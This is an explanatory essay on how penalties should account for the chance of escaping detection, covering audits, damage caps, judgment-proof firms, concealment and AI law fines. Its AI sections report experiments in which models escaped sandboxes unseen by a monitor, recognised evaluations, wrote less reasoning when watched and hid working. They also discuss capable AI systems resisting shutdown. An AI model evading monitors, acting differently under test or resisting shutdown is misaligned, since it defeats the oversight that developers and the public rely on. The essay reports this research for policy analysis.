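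Suppose investigators expose fraud at 6% of Andersen's former clients and at 2% of similar companies. If they found every fraud among the former clients, the normal detection probability is 2% divided by 6%, or one in three. If they found only 80% of the frauds, the true rate of fraud is 7.5% and the normal detection probability is 27%. The ratio of the two exposure rates is therefore an upper limit on the normal detection probability. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate that this ratio is about one third, and that around 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in a given year.

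I find this method more convincing than counting cartel lifetimes, since it depends on a change that individual offenders didn't choose.

The method still assumes that Andersen's clients were ordinary companies before the auditor collapsed, and a regulator can't arrange a similar event whenever it wants a new estimate.

### Small errors at low probabilities

An error of one percentage point in the estimated probability of detection matters much more when detection is rare. If a violation causes $1 million in harm and the regulator believes the probability is 50% when it is 49%, the penalty is $2 million when it should be $2.04 million. If the regulator believes the probability is 2% when it is 1%, the penalty is $50 million when it should be $100 million, and violators expect to pay only half the harm.

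When the probability of detection is low, underestimating it also distorts the penalty more than overestimating it by the same amount. If the true probability is 2%, a regulator that guesses 3% sets the penalty a third too low, while one that guesses 1% sets it at twice the right amount.

Ormosi's estimates show how wide the uncertainty can be. His detection rate for 2005 is 8.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7% to 23.7%, which gives multipliers from about four to 37. The range for Peru, 18% to 31%, is much narrower and gives multipliers between 3.2 and 5.6, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong. Since most of the known biases make detection look more likely than it is, penalties based on these estimates will tend to be too low.

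### Random audits

A regulator can avoid much of this uncertainty by setting the detection probability itself. Suppose it audits a random 5% of firms each year, and an audit always finds any violation. A firm that breaks the rules then has a 5% chance of being punished that year, however cautious it is, and the multiplier is 20. The regulator doesn't need to know how many firms are breaking the rules. It still has to know what share of violations its audits find, because if they find only 80%, the probability falls to 4% and the multiplier rises to 25.

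Random audits can also measure how well ordinary enforcement works. If a tax authority audits 1,000 of 100,000 returns at random and finds cheating in 120, that suggests about 12,000 of the 100,000 are dishonest. If ordinary enforcement penalises 600 of those, its detection probability is 5%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true number of dishonest returns is probably between 10,000 and 14,000, and the detection probability between 4.3% and 6%. This calculation wouldn't work with ordinary audits, because officials choose those returns for looking suspicious.

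The US Internal Revenue Service audits random samples of taxpayers to estimate how much evasion goes undetected. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues found in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (2021) that these audits missed most of the sophisticated evasion that ran through offshore accounts and privately held businesses. Random selection gives a rich tax evader the same chance of an audit as anyone else, but the auditor may still miss the offshore account. A regulator that assumed that audits caught all evasion would set the penalty too low for the people who hide their income best.

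### What AI incident reports leave out

For harm from AI systems, the most accessible records are public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news stories. These collections can show that a kind of failure happens and how it came about, but they can't be used to calculate a detection probability because nobody knows how many similar failures went unreported. If the number of entries doubles in a year, the systems may have become more dangerous, more people may be using them, or journalists may be paying closer attention.

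Comparing two databases might not show how many incidents are missing. If both draw on the same newspapers, most incidents in one will also appear in the other, so the capture-recapture formula will give a low estimate of the number missing. Harms that no newspaper covered would be missed by both, like the night-time discharges in the inspectors' example.

*Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) describes why some of these harms attract no coverage. A parole algorithm that treats black prisoners worse than similar white prisoners is much harder to spot than a driverless car crash, since each prisoner sees only one decision. The pattern may appear only after someone compares outcomes for many people, and the company may control the data needed to do so. Lemley and Casey add that large corporate conspiracies are often exposed because many people know about them, while a robotics firm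 may need fewer people to hide wrongdoing.

They conclude that the share of undetected harm is especially hard to estimate for newly introduced technologies. In the cartel studies, Bryant and Eckard had 28 years of cases, and Ormosi needed firms that offended, got caught and offended again. A developer may replace an AI model before anyone can collect a comparable record.

Measuring under-reporting requires a second source of evidence about how many harms occurred. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared voluntary reports of drug side effects with such evidence, and the median share that went unreported was 94%. There is no reason to expect the same figure for AI, but a similar study could use a full review of what a sample of AI systems did as its second source.

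### Whether detection rates in tests hold in use

Tests of AI systems can provide that kind of full count because the people running them can inspect every run. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise. A developer who knows the number of violations can check how many a monitor catches. The developer then has to decide whether the monitor will do as well once people use the system for real work.

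The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gives reasons for doubt. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the common practice of using one AI model to check another's actions and chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

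One experiment asked models to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the results in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A penalty based on how often the monitor caught the earlier models could therefore be badly out of date for the new one.

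The 45% is a share of only the runs in which the model made an attempt. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught at most 55% of attempts, because some of the remaining attempts may have failed without the monitor noticing.

The detection rate also depends on the mix of attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of complicated attempts and 50% of simple ones. It would catch 72.5% in a test with equal numbers of each, but 54.5% in ordinary use if nine in ten attempts there are simple, even though the model and the monitor are the same.

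Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that the same model's awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts. Cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The direction matters for the multiplier because tests will understate the monitor's detection rate if the model hides its misconduct more carefully when it suspects a test, and overstate it if the model misbehaves more openly. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, which would leave a monitor with less to read in such a test.

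AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. It tested whether models could leave chosen content out of their reasoning by explicitly telling them to, so the results don't show how often models do this unprompted. But the trend is unlikely to reverse by itself. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up, though this forecast relies on two imperfect measures.

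A developer could borrow the tax authority's method by having people examine a random sample of real work in full and count the misconduct the monitor missed. This would measure detection in use, and the developer could repeat it for each new model. It would work only if the reviewers could recognise misconduct that the monitor couldn't. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing down any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. When a model can do that much without a written trace, the reviewers and the monitor may miss the same cases.

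## Limits on how large a penalty can be

Even a court that knows the detection probability exactly may be unable to impose the penalty that the formula calls for. The violator may not have that much money, or the law may not allow so large a sum. Let *F* be the largest penalty that a court can impose and collect. The formula calls for *h*/*p*, which has to be no greater than *F*, so the lowest detection probability at which the rule can work is

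p_min = h / F.

Suppose a violation does $10 million of harm and the largest possible penalty is $50 million. The formula then works only if the probability of detection is at least 20%. At 10%, the formula gives a penalty of $100 million, but the court can impose only $50 million, so the violator expects to pay $5 million, half the harm. A larger multiplier can't raise the penalty above the maximum, so making up the other half requires better detection or a nonmonetary sanction.

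The minimum probability of detection depends on what the penalty has to achieve. If the largest possible penalty is $50 million and a $4 million precaution would prevent the $10 million harm, a probability just over 8% is enough under a fault-based rule. If the violator gains $30 million from the conduct, stopping it altogether would require a probability above 60%.

Some ceilings are multiples of the harm rather than fixed sums. If total damages can't exceed ten times the harm, they can be fully scaled only when the probability of detection is at least 10%, whether the harm is $1,000 or $1 billion.

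### What the violator can pay

Economists call someone who can't pay the full penalty judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an injurer who has $30,000 and causes $100,000 of harm. This injurer can lose at most $30,000, and so will treat the accident exactly like one that does $30,000 of harm.

Let *x* be the cost of care, *q*(*x*) the probability of an accident, *L* the loss and *A* the injurer's assets. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *q*(*x*)*L*. A risk-neutral injurer who can't pay *L* minimises *x* + *q*(*x*)*A* instead, and so takes less care the poorer he is.

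Suppose an injurer with $30,000 in assets could take a $2,000 precaution that cuts the risk of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 5%. The precaution prevents $5,000 of expected harm, but under strict liability it saves him only 5% of $30,000, or $1,500, so he skips it. He would need more than $40,000 in assets for the precaution to save him more than it costs. Under negligence, he owes nothing if he takes care, so the precaution saves him 10% of $30,000, or $3,000, and he takes it. Shavell proves that, in general, injurers start to take proper care under negligence at a level of assets below the harm they might cause.

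Under a negligence rule, parties that can't pay for all the harm they might cause can still take up activities that are too dangerous to be worthwhile. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, because $100 million is all it can lose.

In Shavell's model, injurers are always caught. When some escape, the multiplier raises the penalty for those who are caught, and more of them can't pay it. A firm worth $10 million can pay for a $6 million leak, but if only one leak in four leads to liability, the formula requires $24 million, which the firm can't pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, note that scholars had used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof" as synonyms, and propose treating them as separate problems. They are right, because a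 larger penalty can compensate for defendants who disappear but not for those who can't pay.

When a fine has taken all of an offender's wealth, the state can still increase the penalty by adding a prison term. Polinsky and Shavell show that the state should exhaust the fine first, since prison costs society more. Under strict liability, a prison term is worth adding only if the extra deterrence outweighs the cost of locking up those who offend anyway. Under a fault-based rule, the threat of prison costs nothing if everyone complies, because nobody is imprisoned.

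Compulsory insurance is another remedy. Injurers with few assets won't buy it voluntarily. If the injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards losses that he would never have paid. A mandate makes him pay for the whole expected loss through the premium, and it works well if the insurer can see how careful he is and charge accordingly. If the insurer can't, the mandate may make him less careful. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy. Without the policy, the utility might pay for better training and more inspections to protect its own $200 million, but being insured gives it less reason to do so.

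Mandatory insurance also works poorly with multiplied damages. Some American states, including California and New York, don't allow insurance against punitive damages, so mandatory insurance there would cover compensation for the harm but not the extra damages added by the multiplier.

### Whether AI companies could pay $20 billion

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly survive a sudden liability of about $20 billion, which he takes to be the most that commercial insurers could cover. Each has net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions. He thinks smaller AI companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't survive it. He is unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose survival would depend on whether investors put in more money or rushed to get out.

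Trout's figures come from the first half of 2025, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $2 billion. The company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). A $20 billion judgment would now equal less than four months of its sales. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026).

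However, these revenues don't leave either company with spare money. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, and OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Both would still need money from investors to pay a bill of that size, although investors have far more reason to rescue a company with these revenues than they did in early 2025.

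If a company can pay at most $20 billion, the amount of harm the formula can deter depends on the probability of detection. The formula works for a $1 billion harm when that probability is at least 5%, and for a $5 billion harm when it is at least 25%. For a harm above $20 billion, the company could not pay the full penalty even if detection were certain. A company that can pay for the harm from every accident it is likely to cause can therefore still be judgment-proof against the multiplied penalty.

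Trout doubts that inability to pay is the industry's main problem, a conclusion he says surprised him, since his earlier paper *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) put it first among the reasons for compulsory insurance. He asks whether the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times, and guesses that they wouldn't. The standard model counts only a company's current assets. It leaves out the future profits that owners would lose in a bankruptcy, which give them more to protect, and the race for market share, which encourages them to take risks. Trout's guess is about only two executives, but it suggests that a company's net assets are a poor measure of the largest penalty it would respond to.

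### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

In the United States, the Supreme Court limits punitive damages under the constitutional guarantee of due process. The main case is *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996). BMW's policy was to repaint cars damaged before sale and sell them as new, without telling the buyer, if the repair cost no more than 3% of the price. Ira Gore, who had bought one, won $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages, which Alabama's highest court cut to $2 million. The Supreme Court found even the reduced award grossly excessive. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to harm, and the civil penalties for similar conduct.

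BMW had sold 983 repainted cars across the country. At $4,000 per car, the multiplier formula would give about $3.9 million if only one buyer collected, which is close to the jury's figure. But only 14 of the cars were sold in Alabama, and the Supreme Court held that the state couldn't punish BMW for sales that were lawful in other states. Counting only the Alabama cars, the formula would give $56,000. When the case went back to Alabama, the state's court reduced the punitive damages to $50,000.

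In *Gore*, the Court left room for the multiplier principle by accepting that a higher ratio might be justified where an injury is hard to detect. Seven years later, in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it gave that argument little weight. Curtis Campbell's insurer had refused to settle a claim against him, exposing him to a judgment far above his policy limit. The award before the Court gave him and his wife $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. Utah's Supreme Court had defended the punitive award partly on the ground that State Farm acted so secretly that it would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. With those figures, the formula would multiply the $1 million by 50,000, giving $50 billion.

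The US Supreme Court replied that the rarity of punishment had little to do with the harm the Campbells had suffered. It held that few punitive awards would be constitutional if their ratio to compensatory damages exceeded single digits, and that the limit may be one to one where compensatory damages are already substantial. The Utah court then set the punitive award at about $9 million.

Courts state limits on punitive damages as a ratio of punitive damages to compensation. If the limit is *r*, the defendant pays at most 1 + *r* times the compensation in total, so the penalty can fully offset the chance of escaping detection only if the probability of detection is at least 1/(1 + *r*).

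| Award or limit | Compensation | Punitive damages | Ratio | Lowest workable detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gore*, struck down | $4,000 | $2 million | 500 | 0.2% |
| *State Farm*, struck down | $1 million | $145 million | 145 | 0.7% |
| *Mathias*, upheld | $5,000 | $186,000 | 37 | 2.6% |
| Highest single-digit ratio | Any | Nine times as much | 9 | 10% |
| Possible limit for large harms | Substantial | The same amount | 1 | 50% |

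The one-to-one limit matters most for large accidents. Under the formula, a company that does $1 billion of harm and has a one-in-five chance of being held liable should pay $5 billion if it is held liable. The limit caps the total at $2 billion, so the company's expected payment is $400 million. The same limits would apply to the punitive damages that some scholars propose for AI risks too large to insure.

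In *Mathias v. Accor* (2003), decided a few months after *State Farm*, a federal appeals court allowed punitive damages far larger than the compensation because the harm was small and the defendant had hidden it. Bedbugs had bitten two guests at a Chicago motel. An exterminator had offered to spray every room for $500, but the motel refused. It kept renting rooms it knew were infested, and its staff told guests that the insects were ticks. Each plaintiff received $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages.

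Judge Posner upheld the awards. He invoked the multiplier principle and noted that the story about ticks may have delayed lawsuits. He also said that with only $5,000 at stake, few victims would otherwise sue a company willing to fight. But nobody estimated the motel's chance of being caught. Posner noticed that the two sums came to $191,000 and that the motel had 191 rooms, so the jury had probably allowed $1,000 a room.

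Calandrillo, in *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, argues that a limit of about ten times the harm has no economic justification. He would base punitive damages on the chance of escaping liability rather than on how offensive the conduct was. He had contributed to a brief against Exxon in a Supreme Court case on punitive damages, but his criticism follows from the formula. Under any fixed ratio, penalties are too small for full deterrence when the probability of detection falls below a certain level, and the Court has never justified setting that level at 10%. The best argument for a limit is that juries set these awards without calculating anything, so companies can't plan for them. The jury in *Mathias* seems to have done this, and may have based its award on the number of rooms in the hotel.

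### Maximum fines in AI laws

Legislatures can fix penalties in advance, and recent AI laws all include a maximum. *Article 101* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models, such as the models behind chatbots, up to 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For practices that the Act prohibits, the original limits were 7% or €35 million, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*.

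The American maximums are much lower. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents. It caps the penalty at $1 million per violation (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *Section 1427*, 2026). An amendment lowered those limits from $10 million and $30 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

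SB 53 uses more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident to define a catastrophe, and the comparison of laws here uses the same amount. The fines punish breaches of duty, not the catastrophe itself. If a developer ignores its own safety framework and thereby raises the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point, the expected harm from the violation is $10 million. The table treats one euro as one dollar. Its last two rows use Anthropic's sales in the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, each multiplied by four to estimate a full year.

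| Maximum fine | Amount | Lowest workable detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, or a first violation of the RAISE Act | $1 million | None: certain punishment covers 10% of the harm |
| Later violations of the RAISE Act | $3 million | None: certain punishment covers 30% |
| AI Act, fixed amount | $15 million | 67% |
| AI Act, 3% of $5.6 billion | $168 million | 6% |
| AI Act, 3% of $68 billion | $2 billion | 0.5% |

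Under the Californian limit, even a developer certain to be caught would pay only a tenth of the expected harm, and a multiplier cannot raise the penalty above the limit. The original $10 million limit would have been just enough if detection were certain. Prosecutors could get closer to the expected harm by treating one lapse as several violations, since the limit applies to each violation.

The European maximum fine rises with the size of the company, which suits an industry where sizes vary so much, but it is based on the previous year's turnover. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, so a maximum based on the earlier year would be about a twelfth of what its current sales imply.

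These figures are too pessimistic if the laws only need to secure compliance. The duties are fault-based, so the expected fine only has to exceed the cost of complying. If following the framework would have cost $500,000, a $1 million fine is enough at any detection probability above 50%. If it would have cost $5 million because it meant delaying a product, the fine is too small even if detection is certain. Some violations are also easy to detect, since anyone can see that a developer hasn't published its framework. But an incident that it failed to report may stay hidden, and a $1 million limit leaves very little room to raise the fine to compensate for that.

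A developer that causes a disaster may also face ordinary lawsuits. The New York law doesn't create a new right to sue over violations, and developers can still argue that somebody else was responsible.

### Equal penalties for unequal offences

Fixed ceilings cause a further problem when detection is unlikely, because the formula then raises the penalties for many different offences to the same maximum. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (first published in 1970), points out that if minor assault and murder both carry the death penalty, the penalties give an attacker no reason to stop short of murder. If a thief loses a hand for stealing $5, he may as well steal $5,000. Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser offence marginal deterrence.

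Suppose a company could hide either a minor defect, doing $5 million of harm, or a serious one, doing $20 million, but not both. It would gain $6 million from hiding the minor defect and $9 million from hiding the serious one. The probability of detection is 10%, so the formula gives penalties of $50 million and $200 million, but the law caps penalties at $50 million.

| Penalties for the minor and serious offence | Expected penalties | Company's net gain from each | What the company does |
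|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million and $200 million | $5 million, $20 million | $1 million, −$11 million | Minor offence |
| $50 million for both | $5 million, $5 million | $1 million, $4 million | Serious offence |
| $10 million and $50 million | $1 million, $5 million | $5 million, $4 million | Minor offence |

With the ceiling in place, the company switches to the serious offence and does $15 million more harm. The lawmaker can get it to choose the minor offence again by cutting the penalty for that offence to $10 million. But companies that would gain between $1 million and $5 million from the minor offence will then commit it too, although each does more harm than it gains. The better penalty depends on how many companies are choosing between the two offences and how many between the minor offence and none.

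Even when a regulator can't raise the penalty for the serious offence any further, it can raise the expected penalty by detecting more of those offences. Stigler observes that the state usually pursues larger crimes more tenaciously. If investigators caught 20% of the serious offences, the expected penalty for them would rise to $10 million and the company would go back to committing the minor one. A regulator that has reached its maximum fine therefore has a good reason to concentrate its inspectors on the worst violations instead of spreading them evenly and relying on the multiplier.

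### Wrongful findings and reluctant juries

Mistakes also reduce what a penalty can achieve. Someone deciding whether to comply compares the penalty for violating with the risk of a penalty anyway. If courts punish a share *p*ᵥ of violators and a share *p*ᶜ of those who complied, violating adds only (*p*ᵥ − *p*ᶜ)*f* to the expected penalty, and the fine that matches the harm becomes

f = h / (pᵥ − pᶜ).

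If a violation causes $10 million of harm and has a 20% chance of being detected, the required fine is $50 million when courts make no errors. If courts also punish 5% of compliant firms, the required fine rises to $67 million, so a $50 million ceiling is too low. Even with a $50 million fine, each compliant firm expects to pay $2.5 million, and some will leave a useful business because of it. Stigler counts wrongful convictions among the costs of enforcement and notes that they encourage crime by making innocence less valuable.

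Juries and judges know they make mistakes, and may demand stronger evidence when the penalty is larger. James Andreoni examined this in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (1991). In a simple version of the argument, a juror weighs the fine *f* that an innocent defendant would wrongly pay against the cost *k* that the juror assigns to letting a guilty one go. The juror convicts only when the probability of guilt exceeds *f*/(*f* + *k*). The table sets *k* at $10 million and uses invented conviction rates for guilty defendants.

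| Fine | Probability of guilt the juror requires | Share of violators convicted | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 40% | $4 million |
| $30 million | 75% | 20% | $6 million |
| $90 million | 90% | 5% | $4.5 million |

Tripling the fine from $30 million to $90 million lowers the expected penalty, because convictions fall by three-quarters. None of these fines is enough for a $10 million harm. Andreoni concludes that setting the same maximum penalty for every crime can encourage crime, and that penalties should rise with the seriousness of the offence, as marginal deterrence also requires. How strong the effect is in real courts is an empirical question. A larger fine reduces deterrence only if the conviction rate falls by a larger factor than the fine rises.

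Jurors may also reject the multiplier for reasons unrelated to doubt. *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (2000), by Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman, reports two studies. In one, people decided how much to award in punitive damages in personal-injury cases that differed only in the probability of detection. They did not award more when detection was unlikely, although the formula requires higher awards in those cases. In the other, substantial majorities disapproved of official policies that raise penalties where detection is unlikely and lower them where it is likely.

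The first result could mean only that the idea doesn't occur to people, in which case a judge could explain it to them. The second is harder to explain that way, because the researchers had spelled out the policy. Both studies used hypothetical questions, and real jurors deliberate together, but the results are consistent with how courts already justify punitive damages, which is by how badly the defendant behaved.

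An agency that calculates penalties in place of a jury may also leave out the probability of detection. Article 101 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement and to keep the fine proportionate. It doesn't mention the probability of detection, although the Commission could perhaps consider it under the requirement that fines be dissuasive.

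### AI systems with nothing to lose

All these ceilings assume that the violator owns something. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that an AI system pursuing its own goals would be in a worse position than any judgment-proof company. It has no property for a court to take, and its developer may already switch it off or retrain it for any reason. In the formula, *F* is close to zero, so even certain detection would not deter the system. Like Stigler's thief, it also loses nothing more by attempting something far worse if it expects the developer to retrain it as soon as anyone discovers its goals.

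Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. A system that profits from trading with people would then have future income that a court could threaten to take away. The threat of losing its current property would not be enough, because a system with $1 million that could gain $10 million from a crime would not be deterred even if it were certain to lose the $1 million. The proposal therefore depends mainly on the expected value of future trade, which would have to exceed whatever the system could gain by force or fraud.

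The penalty can instead fall on someone else, a remedy Shavell lists for judgment-proof injurers. Making employers liable for their employees, or parents for their children, reduces harm to the extent that the liable party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A developer has assets, and it can retrain its system, restrict access to it or keep it off the market. If the developer is liable, the system needs no property, and the largest possible penalty is whatever the developer can pay. A developer can also penalise the system directly during training, though training methods often rescale or cap the penalty.

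The reply works as long as the developer stays in control of the system. Salib and Goldstein are mostly concerned with systems capable enough to resist being switched off. Fining the developer after such a system has escaped gives the system no reason to behave. The prospect of a fine does give the developer a reason to prevent the escape, if the developer expects to survive and pay.

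## How offenders and inspectors react to larger penalties

The formula assumes that the detection probability stays the same when the penalty rises. But a larger penalty gives violators more reason to hide what they did, and it can change how hard employers and inspectors look for violations. If the detection probability falls as a result, a penalty based on the old probability will be too small.

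### Spending money to avoid detection

Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, lets offenders spend money to lower their chance of being caught. Let *x* be a violator's spending on avoidance and *p*(*x*) the detection probability, which falls as *x* rises. The violator chooses *x* to minimise

x + p(x) f,

the cost of hiding plus the expected fine. Another dollar of hiding is worth spending as long as it lowers the expected fine by more than a dollar.

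Suppose a firm that hides nothing has a 50% chance of detection, and that spending lowers this chance according to

p(x) = 0.5 · exp(−x/10),

with all amounts in millions of dollars. The first dollar of hiding reduces the expected fine by 0.05*f* dollars, so hiding doesn't pay until the fine exceeds $20 million. Above that level, the firm's best choice is *x* = 10 ln(*f*/20), which makes the detection probability 10/*f*.

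| Fine | Avoidance spending | Detection probability | Expected fine | Firm's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | None | 50% | $5 million | $5 million |
| $20 million | None | 50% | $10 million | $10 million |
| $100 million | $16 million | 10% | $10 million | $26 million |
| $1 billion | $39 million | 1% | $10 million | $49 million |

Once the fine passes $20 million, the expected fine stays at $10 million, because the probability of detection falls in proportion as the fine rises. If the violation does more than $10 million of harm, no fine satisfies *f* = *h*/*p*. If the harm is $30 million, for example, a regulator that sees a detection probability of 50% sets the fine at $60 million. Firms start hiding the violation, detection drops to 17%, and the formula now gives $180 million. At that fine, detection drops to 5.6% and the formula gives $540 million. Each further adjustment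 would triple the fine again.

The larger fines still deter some firms. Sanchirico (2006) points out in *Detection Avoidance* that a rational violator's total cost keeps rising with the penalty, since hiding is expensive. In the example, raising the fine from $100 million to $1 billion raises the total cost from $26 million to $49 million, so firms that would have gained an amount between those two totals give up the violation. But each further dollar of fine adds only *p* dollars to the total cost, which is ten cents at a fine of $100 million and one cent at $1 billion.

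A regulator could therefore set the fine so that the firm's total cost, rather than the expected fine, equals the $30 million harm. A fine of $148 million would do this, but $20 million of the total cost would be spent on hiding, which benefits nobody else, whereas a fine at least goes to the state.

Suppose the gains of 100 firms range evenly from zero to $100 million. With a fine of $20 million, 90 of them commit the violation and none hides it. Raising the fine to $148 million deters 20 of the 90. They would each have gained $20 million on average and done $30 million of harm, so deterring them saves society $200 million. The other 70 still commit the violation and spend $20 million each on hiding it, which wastes $1.4 billion. If each violation instead did $200 million of harm, deterring the same 20 firms would save $3.6 billion, and the higher fine would be worth the waste. Malik therefore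 concludes that the highest possible fine isn't necessarily the best one.

The expected fine stays constant only because of the curve chosen for *p*(*x*). If the returns to hiding diminish faster, with *p*(*x*) = 5/(10 + *x*), the formula does have a solution for the $30 million harm, which is a fine of $180 million. At that fine, the firm spends $20 million on hiding and has a one-in-six chance of detection. The correct multiplier is then six, although a regulator using the detection rate from before the change would have chosen two. If instead a firm can buy complete concealment for $30 million, any fine above $60 million would make hiding worthwhile and reduce detection to zero, so no fine could cost the firm more than $30 million.

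The liability rule also affects how much firms hide. Deffains and Rouillon (2018), in *Economics of Liability Precaution versus Avoidance*, find that when injurers can evade liability, the expected fine under strict liability should be lower than the harm, and that only a negligence rule is efficient. Under negligence, a firm that took proper care isn't liable, so it has no reason to hide.

Malik also considers screening, or treating offenders differently according to what they stand to gain. If a court knew each firm's gain, it could fine only the firms whose gain was less than the harm they caused. A large enough fine would deter those firms, and the others would have no fine to avoid. Sanchirico objects that firms would then spend money hiding their gains and the harm.

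### Fewer inspections and larger fines

Becker argued for cutting detection and raising fines together, which need not increase hiding. In the first example above, the amount firms spend on hiding depends only on the fine multiplied by the detection probability of a firm that doesn't hide. If the state halves its patrols, this probability falls from 50% to 25%. If it also doubles the fine from $100 million to $200 million, firms still spend $16 million on hiding and deterrence is the same.

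In *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, Langlais (2008) shows that the maximum fine remains efficient whenever offenders' efforts to hide respond more to the frequency of punishment than to its severity. Cutting patrols then reduces hiding by more than the larger fine increases it. In his model, which assumes that policing and hiding reinforce each other, a harsher policy can lead to fewer arrests and more crimes. A regulator that raises its fines and then catches fewer violators therefore can't conclude that the fines are working.

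### Volkswagen and the punishment of cover-ups

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. American law allowed a fine of up to $37,500 for each of the 482,000 American cars in the first accusation, or roughly $18 billion in total. But the cars would have passed the standard laboratory test however often regulators repeated it. The higher emissions came to light after researchers at West Virginia University measured them on the road.

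When regulators asked about the road results, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. Employees later deleted documents because they expected an investigation. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to charges that included obstruction of justice and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties.

The Volkswagen case shows that the probability of detection can depend on which detection method the violator has prepared for. It also shows one cover-up leading to another, since Volkswagen gave false explanations to hide the software that had hidden the pollution. The case doesn't prove that large fines cause concealment, because Volkswagen couldn't legally have sold the cars at all if they had failed the test.

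An obvious response is to punish the concealment too. Sanchirico accepts that this helps to deter the original violation, because hiding the violation then carries its own penalty. But people who still violate the law then have a reason to hide the concealment as well. He cites a fraud lawsuit in which the bank Morgan Stanley failed to hand over emails that a court had ordered it to produce. When the court ordered it to produce documents about that failure, it withheld some of those too.

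In his numerical example, the fine for any act of concealment rises from $400,000 to $1 million. A violator can spend another $1,000 to cover up an earlier cover-up. This lowers the chance of a fine for the first cover-up by two percentage points but adds a one-point chance of a fine for the second. The second cover-up therefore saves an expected $8,000 and risks an expected $4,000 at the old fine, compared with $20,000 and $10,000 at the new one. Its net benefit, before the $1,000 cost, rises from $4,000 to $10,000, so the larger fine encourages it.

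To prevent this, the penalty would have to be higher for each further layer of concealment, and courts can rarely tell the layers apart. When Sanchirico wrote, American sentencing guidelines set lower penalties for further layers. For a defendant with no criminal record, obstructing justice typically meant about 18 months in prison, obstructing the investigation of that obstruction added about six months, and any further layer added nothing.

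Sanchirico would therefore have enforcers put more effort into making concealment less effective. Investigators can question witnesses without letting them consult notes, which makes an invented story harder to keep straight. Prosecutors can offer separate deals to conspirators, who then have a reason to keep copies of documents that the others want destroyed.

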